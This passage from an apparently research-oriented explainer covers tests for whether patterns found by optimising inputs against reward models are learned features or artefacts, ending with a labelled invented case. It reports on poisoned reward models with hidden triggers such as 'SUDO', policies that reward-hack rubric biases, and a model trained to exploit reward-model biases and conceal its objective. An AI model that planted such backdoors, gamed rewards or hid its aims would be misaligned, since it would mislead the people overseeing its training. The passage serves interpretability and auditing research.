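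It also helps to check whether the comparisons could have taught the feature. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches labelled data for simple cues that predict the labels. In RewardBench 2, it found that length and formatting were strong cues in one part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly in the safety part, and a teacherly opening predicted the label in the maths questions. This analysis used no reward model, so it shows what a model could learn from such data but not whether any model learned it.

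Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, test a reward model directly for biases that a language model proposes and refines over several rounds. They recovered known biases and found that one leading reward model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing. A long run of spaces in an optimised string would probably look like noise even if it reflected this bias, so a pattern's appearance is not a safe reason to call it an artefact.

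### Repeating the search

If searches from many different starting strings produce the same content, it probably comes from the reward model. If each search produces something different, much of the content may come from the starting strings, or the searches may have got stuck in local optima. Christian and colleagues ran a small version of this test, starting searches from a row of x's and from a sentence.

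A few searches can miss a rare pattern. If a pattern appears in none of 20 independent searches, it could still occur in up to 14% of searches, because a pattern that frequent has a 5% chance of being absent from all 20. The searches should differ in length and prior as well as starting string, since anything they share could cause a shared result.

Consistent results are not enough to establish a learned feature, since the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues also produced them. Differing results do not rule one out either. If a model has learned to score warmth, one search might find "bliss" and another "friend", so researchers should compare the meanings of the results as well as the words.

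### Searching a control model

Another test is to run the same search on a model that can't have learned the feature from people's choices. This control can be the base model with a random final layer, or a reward model trained on the usual pairs of answers with the winner of each pair chosen at random. If a pattern appears only in searches on the real reward model, it depends on the human comparisons. If it appears just as often with the controls, the search, the prior or the base model is a more likely source.

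Julius Adebayo and colleagues used controls of this kind in 2018 to check saliency maps for image classifiers. They found that some popular methods gave similar maps whether or not the network had been trained. Michaud and colleagues cite these checks in support of the gradient method they used. The test seems to have been proposed, but not yet run, for inputs optimised against reward models.

When preference labels are shuffled, nothing in the answers predicts them, so on new pairs a model can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A control model that has learned this gives almost every answer the same score, and its highest score may be tiny compared with the real model's. Researchers should therefore compare the patterns that the searches find, or scores measured in standard deviations.

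The choice of control also matters. A network with entirely random weights would probably give results unlike any real reward model's, so almost every pattern would pass the test. A base model with a random final layer is a harder test, but it already contains what the language model learned from text. If a search on it returned "love", the preference might be an inherited feature that also raises the scores of ordinary paragraphs. Finding a pattern in a control therefore shows that the comparisons were not needed to produce it, but not that it is an artefact.

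### Scoring the input with other reward models

Retraining a reward model on the same comparisons, but from different random starting weights, should produce a model with most of the same features and different artefacts. If an optimised input also scores far above ordinary answers when the new model scores both, it probably contains a learned feature. If its score falls to the new model's ordinary level, the original high score probably depended on the first model's particular weights.

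Changing the base model tests whether a pattern was inherited from it. A pattern that works on every new reward model with the same base, but on none with another base, is probably inherited. Fein and colleagues chose their five reward models partly to allow this comparison. Three shared a training pipeline but differed in base model or size, so differences in their biases could not come from the pipeline. Christian and colleagues have published the saved copies from their controlled experiments with Gemma and Llama, so other researchers can run this test without training anything.

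The attacks that Adv-RM found rarely transferred to other models, but this does not prove that they exploited blind spots. A search adapts its input to one network, so the input may lose much of its effect on another network that has learned the same feature. Deleting one pattern at a time and measuring how much each deletion lowers each model's score helps to tell the two cases apart.

Agreement between reward models can also mislead. Models trained on the same comparisons can all learn that longer answers win, so their agreement doesn't show that people want longer answers. And if the optimised input is fairly fluent, other models may score it highly for its real qualities, as in *Alignment Tampering*.

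### Looking inside the network

Geirhos and colleagues compared the paths that optimised images and photographs take through a classifier. A similar comparison is possible in a reward model, but the raw activations are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and work out what each one responds to from the texts that activate it.

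An optimised input probably reflects something the model has learned if it gets its score through features that also affect the scores of ordinary answers. It is more likely to be an artefact if it depends on features that are almost never active in ordinary text.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to build high-scoring answers from known features. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. The analysis used autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of six layers, and the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences. The author used a quick approximation to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effect. For example, removing the feature that matched "I don't know"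 raised the score of an answer containing that phrase from 4.79 to 6.02.

The author then wrote new text to activate these features. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score. So did having the chatbot admit that it was wrong and the user was right. Finally, the author combined several such phrases into one odd answer. The author had already identified the features from ordinary comparisons, so the odd answer's high score probably reflects what the model had learned, even though a search might have found similar text.

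The explanation was incomplete. Removing the features for apologies lowered the score, but not to the level of the plain answer. Features that responded to film titles and famous names did not work at all when the author tried them in new text.

In the comments, one reader asked whether it would be just as good to read high-scoring answers, notice a phrase and try adding it. The author replied that the autoencoder also shows what else an edit has changed, such as a full stop lost when shortening an answer. Another reader suggested that the made-up answers might show only how the model behaves out of distribution, and counted web addresses in the training data because the model strongly penalised them. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer contained one, and in 199 pairs only the chosen answer did. A model that scored answers only on whether they contained a web address would learn a penalty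 of ln(940/199), or about 1.55 points. The model could therefore have learned the penalty from the comparisons, although the penalty favours the rejected answer in those 199 pairs.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines altered answers that reverse a reward model's preference while keeping their meaning. In some, GPT-4o replaced the words with the largest gradients. In others, the researchers added a sentence calling the worse answer "helpful and safe" and a warning to the better one. They trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from the originals. On comparisons about harmlessness, its accuracy for reworded pairs was 51–56% with raw activations and 92–95% with autoencoder features.

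So altered text can leave a clear trace inside a reward model even when it reads normally. But the classifier had seen other examples of the same kind of alteration during training. A difference from ordinary text is also not enough to identify an artefact, because an exaggerated version of a learned feature would look different too. The autoencoder may also be unreliable on gibberish, because it learned its dictionary from ordinary text, so researchers should first check how accurately it reconstructs the activations.

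Some reward models now have an autoencoder built in. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call theirs SARM. It computes the score as

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is how active feature i is at the last token and wᵢ is its weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Anyone can therefore list exactly which features produced an optimised input's score, then check how often they are active in ordinary answers.

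One of SARM's features responds to calculations and programming and has a positive weight. A similar feature might explain why code fragments ranked highly in one of the one-word lists, though SARM is a different model. The list of feature contributions is exact, but the feature names are inexact because GPT-4o wrote them after reading ordinary texts that activate each feature, and gibberish could activate the same feature for some other reason.

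Two earlier methods also connect autoencoder features to preferences. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small reward model from the features that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. For a dataset about truthfulness, four of its top ten features concerned whether a statement was correct, and another concerned jokes and pranks. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in an existing reward model and uses them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean. This is a useful further check because a feature that helps predict the effect of changing the data is probably more than a label on a group of texts.

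### Planting a known rule

These tests all examine a pattern after a search has found it. Researchers can also test the search itself by planting a rule in a reward model and checking whether someone who doesn't know the rule can recover it. If the search usually finds the rule, similar patterns it finds in other models are more credible. If it returns strings without the rule, it can miss real features, and some of what it returns may be artefacts.

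Suitable reward models already exist. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes how to plant a trigger by adding a word or sentence to 1% of the training samples and labelling them as preferred. The model still scores normal answers correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the trigger. The study of altered answers used a model trained on data with 10% poisoned examples, in which ending the prompt with "SUDO" reverses the preference. Suppressing the features that the trigger overactivated restored 95% of the reversed preferences, compared with 26–44% for reworded answers across the four models.

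How hard a planted rule is to find depends on its form. Exhaustive scoring would easily find a one-word trigger in an answer. A fixed sentence that works only when complete might be almost impossible to find, because a partial version would not raise the score and the gradient might not indicate the missing words. No search over answers could find "SUDO", since that trigger is in the prompt. A planted rule may also be cruder than anything a model learns from people, so a method that finds one may still miss subtler features.

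Training length also matters when a policy is used as the search. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied known biases in a reward based on written criteria. Policies began to exploit these biases between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. They began sooner when answers that showed the bias also tended to do the task well. Stopping at step 200 would therefore have missed some biases, most likely those least connected with doing the task well.

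Auditors have also practised on planted flaws. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a language model from an exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. The flaw is in the policy (the language model itself), so the exercise doesn't test searches on a reward model. Such a test could plant a rule in a reward model and count how often a search recovers it, but this still seems to be a proposal.

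### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A search for the highest-scoring answer to a question about growing basil indoors returns a string that repeats "verified sources" and the code fragment "endif" among words about watering. The string scores 14.0. Ordinary answers to the question average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the string is 8 standard deviations above the mean. Deleting "verified sources" lowers its score by 1.2 points, and deleting "endif" lowers it by 9.0.

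Researchers first add each pattern to 400 ordinary answers. Beginning a sentence with "Verified sources agree that" raises the score by 0.60 points on average, while "Many people agree that" raises it by 0.05. The difference of 0.55 has a standard deviation of 1.0 across answers, so its standard error is 1.0/√400, or 0.05, and chance is a very poor explanation for it. Adding "endif" lowers the score by 0.30 and adding a made-up word lowers it by 0.28, a difference of 0.02 that is well within the error.

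Among 10,000 ordinary answers to many questions, "verified sources" appears in 6% of the 500 highest-scoring answers and 2% of the rest. "Endif" appears in 3% and 0.4%. This larger relative difference isn't good evidence that "endif" is a learned feature, because this reward model tends to score answers about programming highly, and among those answers, the ones with "endif" score no higher than the ones without it.

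The next step is to run 20 new searches from different starting points. "Verified sources" or a close variant appears in 17 of the results, and "endif" appears in 4. In 60 searches on three control models trained with shuffled labels, "verified sources" or a close variant appears in 1 result and "endif" in 11. "Endif" therefore appears about as often when the models are trained without real human preferences (18%) as with them (20%).

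The researchers also train four more reward models on the same comparisons, two with new random seeds and two with other base models. In the optimised string, "verified sources" raises these models' scores by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, close to the 0.8 it adds on the original model. "Endif" adds 6 standard deviations on the original and almost nothing on the others. The two patterns also differ in which autoencoder features they activate. Eight of the ten features most responsible for the effect of "verified sources" are also active when the phrase appears in ordinary answers, compared with only one of the ten for "endif" when it appears in ordinary code.

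Finally, they plant two rules in fresh copies of the reward model. The search recovers a one-word rule in 14 of 20 runs and a five-word sentence in none. It can evidently find short patterns, but the model may have learned longer ones that the search has missed.

To test whether people want the phrase, the researchers ask labellers to compare the edited answers. Labellers choose the version with "verified sources" 49% of the time, whereas the reward model's preference of 0.55 points implies 63%, so the phrase is a spurious feature. It accounts for only a tenth of the 12 points by which the string beats an average answer. "Endif" accounts for three-quarters, so most of the string's lead is an artefact.

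| Test (invented results) | "Verified sources" | Verdict | "Endif" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to ordinary answers, compared with a neutral addition | +0.55 points | Learned feature | −0.02 points | Artefact |
| Frequency in the top 5% of ordinary answers and in the rest | 6% and 2% | Weak support for a feature | 3% and 0.4%, but no effect among programming answers | No support for a feature |
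| Repeated searches | 17 of 20 | Comes from the reward model | 4 of 20 | Unclear |
| Searches on control models | 1 of 60 | Depends on human comparisons | 11 of 60 | Does not depend on them |
| Average effect on other reward models | 0.75 standard deviations | Shared feature | About 0 | Specific to one network |
| Internal features also active in ordinary text | 8 of 10 | Learned feature | 1 of 10 | Artefact |
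| Planted rules | One-word rule found in 14 of 20 runs, five-word rule in none | Search can find short patterns | Same result | Same verdict |
| Choices by labellers | 49% prefer it | Not wanted | Not tested | None |
| Overall | | Spurious learned feature | | Artefact, and an exploit |
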